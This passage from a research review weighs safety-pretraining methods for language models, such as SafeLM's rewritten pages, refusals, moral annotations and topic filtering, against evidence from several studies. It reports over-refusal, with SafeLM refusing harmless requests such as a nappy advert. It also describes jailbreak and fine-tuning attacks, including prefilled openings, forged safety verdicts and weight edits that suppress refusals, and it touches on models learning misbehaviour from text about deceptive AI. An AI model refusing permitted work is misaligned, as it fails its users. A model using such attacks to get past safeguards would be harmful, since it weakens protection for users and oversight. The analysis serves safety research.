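The full recipe lowered the rate by 30.4 percentage points. Replacing the unaltered web text with safe pages and rewrites accounted for 5.2 of those points, or about a sixth. The refusals and moral lessons together accounted for 13.6 points, and the tags and SafeBeam for the other 11.6. The rate rose when the text was filtered to only the safest pages. Measured from that higher rate, the reduction from rewriting is twice as large, but half of it only reverses the rise.

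Adding moral education produced the lowest rate of the data-only models, but it reduced the rate less than any of the other three steps. Maini and colleagues nevertheless write that it brought the largest gain.

Even the size of each reduction depends on the order in which the data were added. Suppose each kind of data removes a fixed proportion of the attacks that still succeed. The measured proportions are 23% for rewriting, 25% for refusals and 20% for moral lessons. Rewriting was added first and removed 10.2 points, but it would have removed only 6.1 if it had been added last. Moral lessons would have removed 8.9 points instead of 5.1 if they had been added first.

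The real interactions between the three kinds of data could be stronger. A model that has learned from millions of refusal dialogues may gain nothing more from rewritten pages, or it may need those pages to recognise what it should refuse. To separate the effects of the three kinds of data, a researcher would have to train eight models, one for each combination. Maini and colleagues trained four of them. They did not train a model on safe pages and refusals without rewrites, which would show whether the rewrites, the most expensive part of the dataset, were necessary.

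### Whether filtering makes a model less safe

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the basis for Maini and colleagues' claim that filtering alone increases risk, but chance could account for a rise of this size. The four request sets contain roughly 320, 50, 100 and 520 requests. If the reported rate is a plain average over the four sets, and a model complies with a share $p$ of the requests in each, the standard error is

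$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{320}+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{520}\right)}$$

For a $p$ of 0.41, the 95% margin on each rate is about 4.5 points either way. Because the models answered the same requests, the difference between their rates is somewhat more certain than this margin implies, but a second training run with different random weights might have changed it.

The filter probably also discarded more harmless pages than harmful ones, so the resulting model may have lacked general knowledge of crime, medicine or history more than it lacked examples of harm.

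Minder and colleagues' filtered baseline, which masks only pages with a score of 3 or more, is a milder test. At 1.7 billion parameters, all five of their main models had attack success rates between 13.9% and 19.4%, so the filtered model and the ordinary one differed by at most 5.5 points. These results don't suggest that filtering did harm, but they can't rule it out, because most of the masked pages were false positives and the model still had every page in its context.

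In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic data were more toxic until the researchers applied a method to suppress it. The study therefore doesn't show that a filtered model is less safe when no such method is used.

In Li and colleagues' artificial world of invented drugs, deleting the harmful direction left the model safer than rewriting it as a warning did, the opposite of SafeLM's ranking.

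| Treatment of the harmful direction | ASR with a supplied opening | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Deleting every statement that mentioned a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The two experiments probably gave different results because their attacks depend on rare facts to different degrees. In the artificial world, an attack succeeds only if the model names the right drug, so any text that preserves that fact helps the attacker. Many requests in the public test sets need no rare fact, so how readily the model refuses matters more.

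The claim is established, at best, for one broad filter, one training run and one kind of test. It is not a good reason for a developer to keep in the training data the rare laboratory procedures that make deletion attractive.

### Attacks by other researchers

Li and colleagues compared SafeLM with their ordinary model and their verdict-trained model. All three refused nearly all plain harmful requests. SafeLM often complied when the researchers supplied the first words of an answer or used optimised suffixes. The verdict-trained model resisted best in every test.

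Some of SafeLM's failures are less alarming than the rates suggest. In one printed example, the model receives the opening of a set of instructions for tax evasion and continues by recommending detailed records and asking an adviser how to comply with the law. The model didn't refuse, but its answer would be of little use to anyone trying to evade tax.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples did more damage, raising the rate of unsafe answers above 75% for both SafeLM and the ordinary model. With SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate was still above 60%. The verdict-trained model's rate was only 7%, but it was the only model with a marker at the start of each answer to prompt a safety check. Without that marker and the replayed post-training examples, its rate also exceeded 75%. Neither kind of pretraining therefore stops a determined attacker who has downloaded the weights.

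For attacks that leave the weights alone, the verdict method has better support, because Li and colleagues tested its two stages separately. These are the results when they supplied the opening of an answer:

| Verdicts in training | No recognisable refusal | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 91.1% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 31.2% | 17.7% |
| Both | 10.9% | 7.5% |

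Pretraining with verdicts did not reduce unsafe answers on its own, but it more than halved those that remained when post-training also used verdicts. Minder and colleagues' comments likewise had little effect on a model's values until the post-training answers matched them. More frequent verdicts also worked better. Models of 360 million parameters gave unsafe answers 21.2% of the time with a verdict every 100 words, compared with 39.4% with a verdict every 300 words.

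Minder and colleagues attacked their own 3-billion-parameter models by editing the weights to suppress refusals. The attack broke the refusals of all five models, and those trained with moral comments lost the most resistance. The models with comments from the start of training still did best on the constitution test and the moral dilemmas. One explanation for the larger loss of resistance is that models trained with comments represent harmful behaviour more clearly, which makes that representation easier to target. If so, the clear representation that Li, Chen and colleagues found useful for suppressing toxicity could be equally useful for removing a safeguard.

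Shang and colleagues found SafeLM more robust to harmful fine-tuning than Li and colleagues did, but Shang's group used a weaker attack, replacing only part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers. The attack success rate against SafeLM was 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%. Against an ordinary model with the same post-training, it was 57.4% with only 10% harmful data. SafeLM thus seems to tolerate some harmful data fairly well, but not a dataset made up almost entirely of harmful examples.

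### Transferring SafeLM's safety to other models

Shang and colleagues also asked whether a developer could get the benefit of SafeLM's pretraining without repeating it. They used distillation, in which one model, the teacher, guides the training of another, the student. The teacher was SafeLM's base model, and the first student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size and design with ordinary pretraining.

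Training works as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt from SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusals or moral lessons.
2. It writes its own continuation.
3. At each token, the software compares the student's probabilities for the next token with SafeLM's.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to SafeLM's.

For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $\hat{y}$ written by the student, the loss is

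$$\ell_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_l \sum_v p_l(v)\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}\right]$$

Here $p_l(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $l$, and $q_l(v)$ is SafeLM's. The loss is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under SafeLM. In practice, the researchers compared only the student's most likely tokens at each position. They gave this loss a weight of 0.7 and added training on ordinary instruction examples, with a weight of 0.3, so that the student would keep its general skills.

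The table gives average attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student guided on its own text by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Student guided on SafeLM's text by SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
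| Student guided on its own text by an ordinary safety-trained model | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

Mathematics training raised the rate by 5.00 points in the student that SafeLM had guided on text the student had written, compared with 11.58 points in the model with ordinary safety training. Both the choice of teacher and the use of the student's own text were necessary. A student trained only on SafeLM's writing doesn't learn what to do after a harmful beginning that SafeLM would never have written.

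SafeLM's general ability is so low in these tests that some of its harmless answers might come from incompetence. But the student keeps nearly all of SmolLM2's ability and still resists better than the version with ordinary safety training, so it must have learned more from SafeLM than an inability to help.

Comparing SafeLM with SmolLM2 is less informative. SmolLM2 scored 49.6% on a broad knowledge test, while the model that Maini and colleagues trained on unaltered text scored 27.4%, so the two ordinary models are far from equivalent. After fine-tuning on mathematics, attacks succeeded 14.2% of the time against SmolLM2 and 38.8% of the time against Maini and colleagues' model. SafeLM did better in both experiments, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which ordinary model it is compared with.

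The test questions matter at least as much. When Shang and colleagues tested the same two kinds of student with different harmful questions and a different grader, the rates after mathematics training rose from 5.2% to 21.4% with SafeLM's guidance and from 14.2% to 38.4% with ordinary safety training. The guided student was still safer, and it remained safer by a smaller margin when 10% of the training data was harmful, but its advantage disappeared at 20% and above.

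SafeLM could also guide larger models from Meta's Llama family, although these divide text into different tokens, so an extra step is needed to match the two models' probabilities. After mathematics fine-tuning, the attack success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama was 11.6% with SafeLM's guidance and 18.7% with ordinary safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. For a model that accepts images as well as text, the rate after fine-tuning on science questions was 8.8% with SafeLM's guidance and 33.3% with ordinary safety training.

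One student model has 8 billion parameters, more than any model in the direct experiments on harmful pretraining text, but it had ordinary pretraining and learned from SafeLM only afterwards. Its results therefore don't show how a model of that size would behave if it had learned from rewritten pages from the start. Because SafeLM was the only teacher trained this way, the experiment also doesn't show which part of SafeLM's training affected the students.

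### Refusing harmless requests

A model can lower its attack success rate simply by refusing more requests. To check for over-refusal, Maini and colleagues gave each model 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. They found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals in this test, although their introduction mentions modest effects on helpfulness.

Minder and colleagues got a much less favourable result for SafeLM. It refused an average of 33.2% of harmless requests across two other collections, while their own 1.7-billion-parameter variants refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. SafeLM also had a lower attack success rate than those variants, which may be partly because it refuses more often.

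The two findings are compatible. Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with an ordinary model given the same post-training, so if the post-training examples caused over-refusal, both models would show it. Minder and colleagues compared models with different post-training. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, its over-refusal fell to 17.3%, almost the same as that of their variants. The refusal dialogues in SafeLM's pretraining data therefore seem to have left little lasting over-refusal, even though some of them probably came from harmless pages with wrong scores. But SafeLM's attack success rate rose with the new post-training, so its original rate depended partly on the original post-training.

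Li and colleagues found a smaller problem with everyday requests. SafeLM refused about 11% of 300 such requests, compared with 6% for their ordinary model and 4% for the verdict-trained one. It refused to write an advertisement for a nappy because the product was for children, and to plan a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate. On a separate test of following precise instructions, it scored 13%, about half as much as the other two models. Li and colleagues blame this on severe over-refusal. Yet a grader preferred SafeLM's answers over reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model, so its answers were often better when it did respond.

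A fair comparison of attack resistance would use models that refuse harmless requests equally often. The closest available case is SafeLM's base model with Minder and colleagues' post-training, which refuses about as many harmless requests as their own models do. But SafeLM was pretrained on ten times as many tokens, so a lower attack success rate would not by itself be evidence for rewriting.

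## Testing whether the model can still produce harm

A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show whether a harmful ability is absent or only held back. To find out, a researcher has to get past the refusal and then check whether the answer would work. Most attacks on SafeLM and similar models test only the first step. Li and colleagues, for example, counted even vague compliance as a success, though a weak model can produce that without being able to give useful help. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, their verdict-trained model answered a request for a tutorial on computer viruses with instructions to "write a programming language" and to delete infected emails.

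A model this weak had little dangerous knowledge to lose, so testing it can't show whether rewriting removes such knowledge. Li and colleagues' artificial world of invented drugs is more useful because software can check every harmful answer. Other researchers removed one hazardous subject from the training data and tested the model on that subject.

### An artificial world of drugs and effects

The invented world, MedSafetyWorld, contains 10,000 compounds and 1,500 outcomes, which are health states such as shortness of breath or relief from fever. Software randomly links single compounds or pairs of compounds to outcomes, labels some outcomes unsafe, and generates hundreds of differently worded statements of each link. For each treatment of the data, Li and colleagues trained a model of 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, so they knew every fact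 the model could have read.

A forward statement goes from a drug to its effect, and a reverse statement goes from an effect back to a drug.

| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | "Drug A leads to lower blood pressure" (allowed) | "Drug B leads to heart failure" (allowed) |
| Reverse | "Lower blood pressure can come from drug A" (allowed) | "Heart failure can come from drug B" (harmful) |

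Only the reverse statement about drug B counts as harmful, because it names a means of causing heart failure. This is a simplification, since a doctor trying to explain a patient's heart failure would also ask what can cause it. One of the printed examples of harmful text is a clinical case report that traces a patient's condition to two drugs.

After pretraining, the models learned to answer the allowed questions and refuse the harmful ones. Li and colleagues then attacked them by supplying the start of an answer or by fine-tuning them on harmless data. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the correct answer, so the success rates measure ability as well as willingness. On average, each outcome has about 13 compounds that can cause it alone. Even if naming any of them counted as correct, a random guess would succeed about once in 750 attempts.

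| Treatment of the harmful direction | ASR with a supplied opening | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Deleted, with safety verdicts added to the remaining text | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deletion left much of the ability in place. The model was still trained on text saying that drug B leads to heart failure, and it was trained to go from effects to drugs on the safe outcomes, so it could combine the two. With 500 harmful questions in the test, each rate has a margin of error of at most about 4 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the gaps between the rows.

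The experiment probably makes this kind of generalisation easier than it would be on real text, where a page about a rare procedure doesn't come in hundreds of wordings. The training data also include texts in which a drug and its outcome appear together with no claim that one causes the other. These texts fall outside the four categories, so the filter may have left them in even when the outcome was unsafe. Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data once as safe reverse questions and once as forward questions about pairs of drugs. If they used reverse questions, the fine-tuning directly trained the skill used in the attack, and the figures in the last column are weaker evidence about fine-tuning on unrelated material such as school mathematics.

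### How far the result for rewriting applies

Li and colleagues describe their rewriting template only as text that explicitly calls the unsafe outcome a dangerous behaviour, and they print no example. The results suggest that the template kept the name of the drug. Without the name, the model could not have learned from the rewrites which drug causes heart failure, and it should have done about as well as the model trained after deletion. Instead, the model trained on rewrites gave the correct answer 12 points more often with a supplied opening and 19 points more often after fine-tuning. The warnings seem to have given the model extra training on the harmful link, although they may also have given it practice in writing about harmful outcomes in general.

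The result therefore applies most directly to rewrites that keep the harmful link and label it, such as the invented SafeWeb version of the pensioner page, which condemns the fraud but lists its steps in order.

A rewrite can also remove the link: "Some drugs can cause heart failure, and giving them to someone for that purpose is a serious crime." Li and colleagues didn't test this kind of rewrite. The result for deletion is the best available estimate of its effect, since such a sentence adds no new information about drug B but doesn't remove the package leaflet that names drug B's side effects. Only deleting all text about unsafe outcomes brought the rates close to zero.

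SafeWeb probably contains both kinds of rewrite, since its prompts allow either. A useful follow-up would train one model on warnings that name the drug and another on warnings of the same length that don't. The difference between their attack success rates would show how much of the problem comes from the link rather than the subject.

### What the verdicts leave in place

The model trained with safety verdicts was trained on the same statements about drugs as the model trained after deletion, so it had the same opportunity to learn the harmful direction. A learned tendency to stop best explains its much lower ASR, and the knowledge is probably still in the model.

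The details of the attack support this. Li and colleagues tried two openings, the word "The" and a forged verdict of "safe", and reported whichever worked better. The forged verdict succeeded 44.2% of the time against a model that had learned verdicts only in post-training, a higher rate than for attacks on the model trained without verdicts. The model with post-training verdicts had apparently learned to rely on the verdict without learning to check it. When verdicts were also included in pretraining, the rate was 7.6%.

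A harder version of the world adds an intermediate step. Each drug changes something in the body, such as heart rate, and two such changes together produce the outcome. To answer a harmful question, the model has to work back through both steps and name two drugs. When verdicts were only in post-training, opening the response with the forged verdict still produced the correct harmful answer 64.2% of the time, compared with 16.8% when verdicts were also in pretraining. Opening with "The" succeeded only 2.2% and 0.4% of the time, respectively. The first model could therefore give the harmful answer to most of the questions, but a test that used only "The" would have missed almost all of this ability.

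### Removing one hazardous subject

Three experiments on real text show that a developer can remove at least part of an ability by deleting a whole subject from the training text. The results in MedSafetyWorld therefore do not mean that deletion never removes an ability.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, larger than any of the models trained on rewritten or annotated harmful web pages. They compiled a list of technical terms from papers on biology relevant to biological weapons, and flagged documents that contained at least two of the terms. In the stricter version of the filter, they deleted every flagged document, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let some back in.

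O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a relatively harmless proxy for knowledge of weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model with the milder filter scored 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the two models scored almost the same, at 45.7% and 44.7%.

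Restoring the missing knowledge to these models was also much harder than undoing refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, and the models resisted more than ten times as long as those with the best post-training protection. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid that post-training protection but had no effect on the filtered models' scores, because a model can't recover a fact from unrelated text if it never learned the fact.

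The filtered models could still use information in a prompt, and they answered questions well when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this attack. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good fine-tuning data to be an attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP and its training texts cost over $200,000 to make. They leave open how much data an attacker would need.

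Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar filter that Anthropic tested for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a reduction of 33% because they measure accuracy above the 25% that guessing gives:

$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = 1-\frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

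The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it already knew little about the subject. The same calculation gives about 52% for O'Brien and colleagues' milder filter, although the questions and models differ. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests at their chosen threshold. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge.

Their results suggest that a classifier that does well on a test set might still be poor at selecting documents to rewrite. Of their classifiers, a large model with written instructions was the best at telling harmful from harmless documents in a test set written by language models. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter did not lower the score on weapons questions and even raised it slightly. They suspect that real web pages were too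 different from the artificial test documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes experiments in removing medical knowledge, as a stand-in for something dangerous, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers used a classifier to label individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. The researchers masked the loss on medical tokens. In one version of the method, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder so that the model couldn't read them.

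They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a model trained on filtered data with compute $C_f$ predicts medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with compute $C_u$. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_u}$$

For the largest model with placeholders, $S$ was more than 7,000, compared with about 30 when the researchers deleted whole documents. This means the model used more than 7,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. An attacker would not need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the knowledge, because fine-tuning on medical text is far more direct. The filtered models still resisted such fine-tuning about ten times better than models that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading unlearning method.

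The loss of ability also showed up in tests closer to real use. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their written answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as an ordinary model's. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, but the largest model tested was only about the size of SafeLM.

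### Why toxicity is different

These three filters worked, but Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, requires no precise information, and a model can acquire it from almost any text. Knowledge of a laboratory method is precise and comes from few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources.

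O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one with ordinary pretraining and one trained on filtered data. The filtered model was, on average, only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning on harmful examples. It was much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several examples of the unwanted behaviour. Circuit breaking protected both models. The result fits the hypothesis, but both models have only 1.7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that it holds for much larger models.

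The two kinds of filter also select pages by different criteria. The safety score rates how objectionable the text is, so a sober review of a dangerous virus could easily score 0 and stay in the data. O'Brien and colleagues' word list catches the review because of its subject, regardless of whether the text warns, instructs or reports. The word list is closer to the broad filter in MedSafetyWorld, which also removed the forward statements. To remove an ability, a developer has to remove the facts in every form, including respectable ones. A pipeline that selects pages by safety score is poorly suited to that task, whether it rewrites the pages or deletes them.

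In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models that had learned little medicine were better than ordinary models at learning to refuse medical questions. For narrow knowledge, this is evidence against another argument by Maini and colleagues, that a model needs to see harmful material to respond to it properly. However, medical questions are easy to recognise from their vocabulary. Experience of similar harmful text may matter more when a harmful request is harder to recognise, such as a polite request for a letter to an elderly neighbour.

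### Whether a warning stops the model from learning

Annotation leaves the harmful text in the data and relies on the added tag or comment to change its effect on the model. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained with quality tags still learns the harmful knowledge, which a later attack could bring out. The objection applies to any annotated page that the developer hasn't masked.

The closest experimental evidence concerns false statements instead of harmful ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on artificial documents about a false fact, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Each training set combined 40,000 of these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages. The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, was far larger than any model in the studies of rewriting. After training, it used the false temperature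 in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. For most kinds of false fact, it also continued to state the false fact as true when told that it had just learned something untrue.

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the start of each document saying that its content was false. The documents still shifted the model's beliefs, though less than before. The model's belief in a claim was about as strong whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all.

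In another experiment, which more closely resembles harmfulness tagging, they began each document with a neutral marker and masked the loss on it. The model brought up the false fact less often in unrelated conversations but believed it almost as firmly. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model had learned both the information and to mention it mainly after the marker. If harmfulness tags work the same way, they could make harmful answers rarer but leave the knowledge accessible to an attacker.

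The comparison is imperfect because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants on thousands of documents about a single claim, whereas a harmful method may appear only a few times in pretraining data. Larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, but those documents carried no warning, and a larger model might make better use of one. On the other hand, a moral comment, unlike a notice of falsehood, gives the model no reason to reject the content. The comment on the pensioner page, for example, condemns the advice without disputing that it works.

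A developer could go further and replace the true facts with false ones. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on hazardous biology in two ways. One version changed names and numbers so that only an expert would notice, and the other replaced the technical content with muddled school biology. They mixed these texts into the last stage of training. The texts made fine-tuning attacks slightly less effective on multiple-choice questions, but they did not convincingly improve on filtering, and they often raised the trained model's score on other tests.

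False text can't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced falsehoods that were inconsistent with one another, whereas Slocum and colleagues succeeded with documents that all described the same false world. Even after ordinary rewriting removes the facts from a page, the page may still make a model more fluent in a hazardous subject, and this fluency can be mistaken for knowledge on a multiple-choice test.

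### Learning a behaviour from text that discusses it

A model can also learn how to behave from descriptions of behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that models chose better after training on artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems. They also trained models on additional documents that described AI systems misbehaving but contained no instructions for misbehaving. These models chose misaligned options more often, and post-training weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

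To address a related risk, Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive its developers or exploit flaws in its training objective. A model trained on these papers might apply what it had read without being reminded of it in the prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Removing the papers could make the model less able and less inclined to behave in these ways, but Chen and colleagues have not tested the idea.

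A model may treat text about AI systems as a description of itself, which it has less reason to do with a news report about a human fraudster. Developers who rewrite a story about a deceptive AI system should pay attention to what the system does in the new version, because a disapproving last paragraph may not outweigh three pages of successful deception.

Educational rewriting may make SafeLM more likely to comply with harmful requests when they are framed as education than when they are stated plainly. SafeLM was trained on billions of tokens in which a teacher or parent explains a harmful subject, and on dialogues in which someone refuses an openly harmful request. A harmful request presented as lesson material looks more like the explanations than the refusals.

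The published attacks by Li and colleagues don't settle the question, because they varied the openings and suffixes but not the stated purpose. In one printed failure, SafeLM responded to a request about breaking into a government database by offering "a hypothetical scenario", then said little more than that an intruder would need valid login details. The answer sounds like a lesson and would help nobody, but one example can't show that the rewritten pages caused the model to answer this way.

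A proper test would give SafeLM the same requests with and without the educational framing, then repeat this with a model trained with the same refusals and tags but without the rewritten pages. The grader would have to count only practical help as harmful, so that SafeLM didn't fail for explaining a danger.

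## Measuring what the model no longer knows

The main argument for rewriting a harmful page is that deleting it would also discard useful knowledge. Maini and colleagues report that models trained on SafeLM's data perform about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained on raw web text, and they take this as evidence that rewriting keeps the facts. The results suggest that general ability survived, but they are much weaker evidence that the facts did, because only one of the nine tests measures open-ended factual recall, and scores on it fell slightly.

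### SafeLM's benchmark results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four versions of the training data.

| Test | Unaltered text | Safest pages only | Plus rewritten pages | Plus refusals and moral lessons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, no answer options) | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | About 0 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 | 25 |
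| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 | About 25 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 | About 25 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 20 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 50 |
| Winogrande (what a word refers to) | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 50 |
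| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 | About 0 |
| **Average** | **42.8** | **42.7** | **43.5** | **42.9** | |

The four averages lie within 0.8 points of each other. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual coverage, but the table shows no such loss. The model trained on the safest pages answered more trivia questions correctly than either model trained on rewritten pages.

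TriviaQA is the best of these tests for finding lost facts, because the model has to produce the answer itself. Its score was 2.2 points lower with rewritten pages than with unaltered text, which means about 6% fewer correct answers. That drop lowers the nine-test average by only about 0.2 points, and the average still rose because of gains on other tests. Winogrande alone rose by 3.7 points, but it measures how well a model works out what a word refers to, so its gain doesn't offset the loss of factual knowledge.

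MMLU also covers a lot of factual knowledge, but models this weak score only a few points above chance on it, and no better than chance on CommonsenseQA. Scores this low can't fall much further, so these two results are poor evidence that knowledge survived.

The fall in TriviaQA could also come from the random starting weights. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score between runs that differ only in those weights, and a researcher trains $n$ models on each version of the data, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions is about

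$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\sigma$ is 1 point. With one run for each version, the margin is 2.8 points, so a fall of 2.2 could be chance. With four runs each, the margin would be 1.4 points, and the same fall would be hard to attribute to chance. The table has one score for each version and no estimate of $\sigma$, so we can't tell from it whether recall fell.

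Even a precise TriviaQA score could make a model seem to have kept its general knowledge when it has lost much of what it knew about a few subjects, such as lynchings or drug overdoses. Suppose that 5% of the questions depend on pages that the pipeline rewrites, and that rewriting halves the model's accuracy on those questions, from 35% to 17.5%. The overall score would fall by only about 0.9 percentage points.

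Missing facts in the rewrites can't fully explain the pattern in the table. If they did, a model that never sees the flagged pages in any form should do worst. One possible explanation is that the rewritten text replaced other text with more facts per page, if all four models had the same training budget. A podcast for schoolchildren probably uses more words per fact than an encyclopedia article.

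### A different result in the timing study

In the timing study by Sam and colleagues, the model trained on the largest amount of changed text scored highest on TriviaQA. The average in the last column below excludes TriviaQA.

| Start of changed text | TriviaQA | Average of seven tests | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 36.7 | 41.2 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 35.6 | 40.5 |
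| Never (safe text only) | 6.0 | 36.1 | 41.1 |

Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier changes may slightly improve general ability, which they attribute to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic text. Nearly all of the benefit over safe text comes from TriviaQA. Without that test, the gap between the first and last rows shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.2.

The result seems to favour rewriting over deletion, since the model trained only on safe text never saw the flagged pages, while the others could learn from the rewrites. But the study has no model trained on the unaltered pages, so it can't show how much of their knowledge the rewrites kept. Some of the changed data was also unsafe pages with warning tags, which keep their original wording, so any model trained on them could have learned facts from them directly.

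The scores are also strangely low. The model trained only on safe text got 6.0%, while the corresponding model in Maini and colleagues' table got 34.6%. The two groups likely got different scores because they ran the test differently. Sam and colleagues gave the models no example questions and answers before each question. Without examples, a base model may keep writing instead of giving a short answer, and the grader can then mark it wrong even if the model knows the fact.

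This could also explain why more changed text helped. SafeLM's data contain many question-and-answer conversations, so a model trained on them for longer may have become better at answering questions without learning more facts. Repeating the test with a few worked examples in the prompt would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Models trained on different amounts of text

Shang and colleagues found that SafeLM scored about 20 points lower than SmolLM2 on four tests of general ability. They call SmolLM2 SafeLM's standard-pretrained counterpart and suggest that safety pretraining may reduce general ability.

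The two models share a design, but SmolLM2 was trained on far more text. SafeLM was pretrained on 600 billion tokens according to Li and colleagues, and 1 trillion according to Minder and colleagues. SmolLM2's developers report about 11 trillion, more than ten times either figure. A model of the same size trained on that much more text should know more, regardless of how safe the text is.

The model that Maini and colleagues trained on unaltered text is a better control. These are the scores on the same four tests:

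| Model and source of the scores | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text (Maini and colleagues) | 27.4 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 27.7 |
| Rewrites, refusals and moral lessons (Maini and colleagues) | 28.8 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 60.6 | 28.5 |
| SafeLM (Shang and colleagues) | 26.6 | 21.1 | 5.3 | 56.7 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2 (Shang and colleagues) | 49.6 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 64.9 | 48.0 |

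The model trained on unaltered text scores about as low as SafeLM, so the safety data can explain at most a small part of the 20-point gap. The two groups may have run the tests differently, but the first two rows come from the same group, and in those rows the model with safety data did slightly better. The gap is most likely due to the amount of training text, though differences in which text was chosen may have added to it.

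Li and colleagues compared SafeLM with their own ordinary model on six tests of general understanding. SafeLM scored 51.7% and the ordinary model scored 47.6%, a lead they attribute to SafeLM's larger number of training tokens. Neither these tests nor those Shang and colleagues used include open-ended questions about facts, so even a comparison of perfectly matched models on them could still miss lost knowledge.

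### Annotation and wide deletion

Annotation leaves the original wording in place, so the text loses no facts. A model could still learn fewer of them because it also has to learn the comments. Minder and colleagues found that models trained with their moral comments generally kept their abilities. The exceptions were the 3-billion-parameter models that trained on comments in midtraining, which did slightly worse. Models with 1.7 billion parameters showed no such drop on the same schedules.

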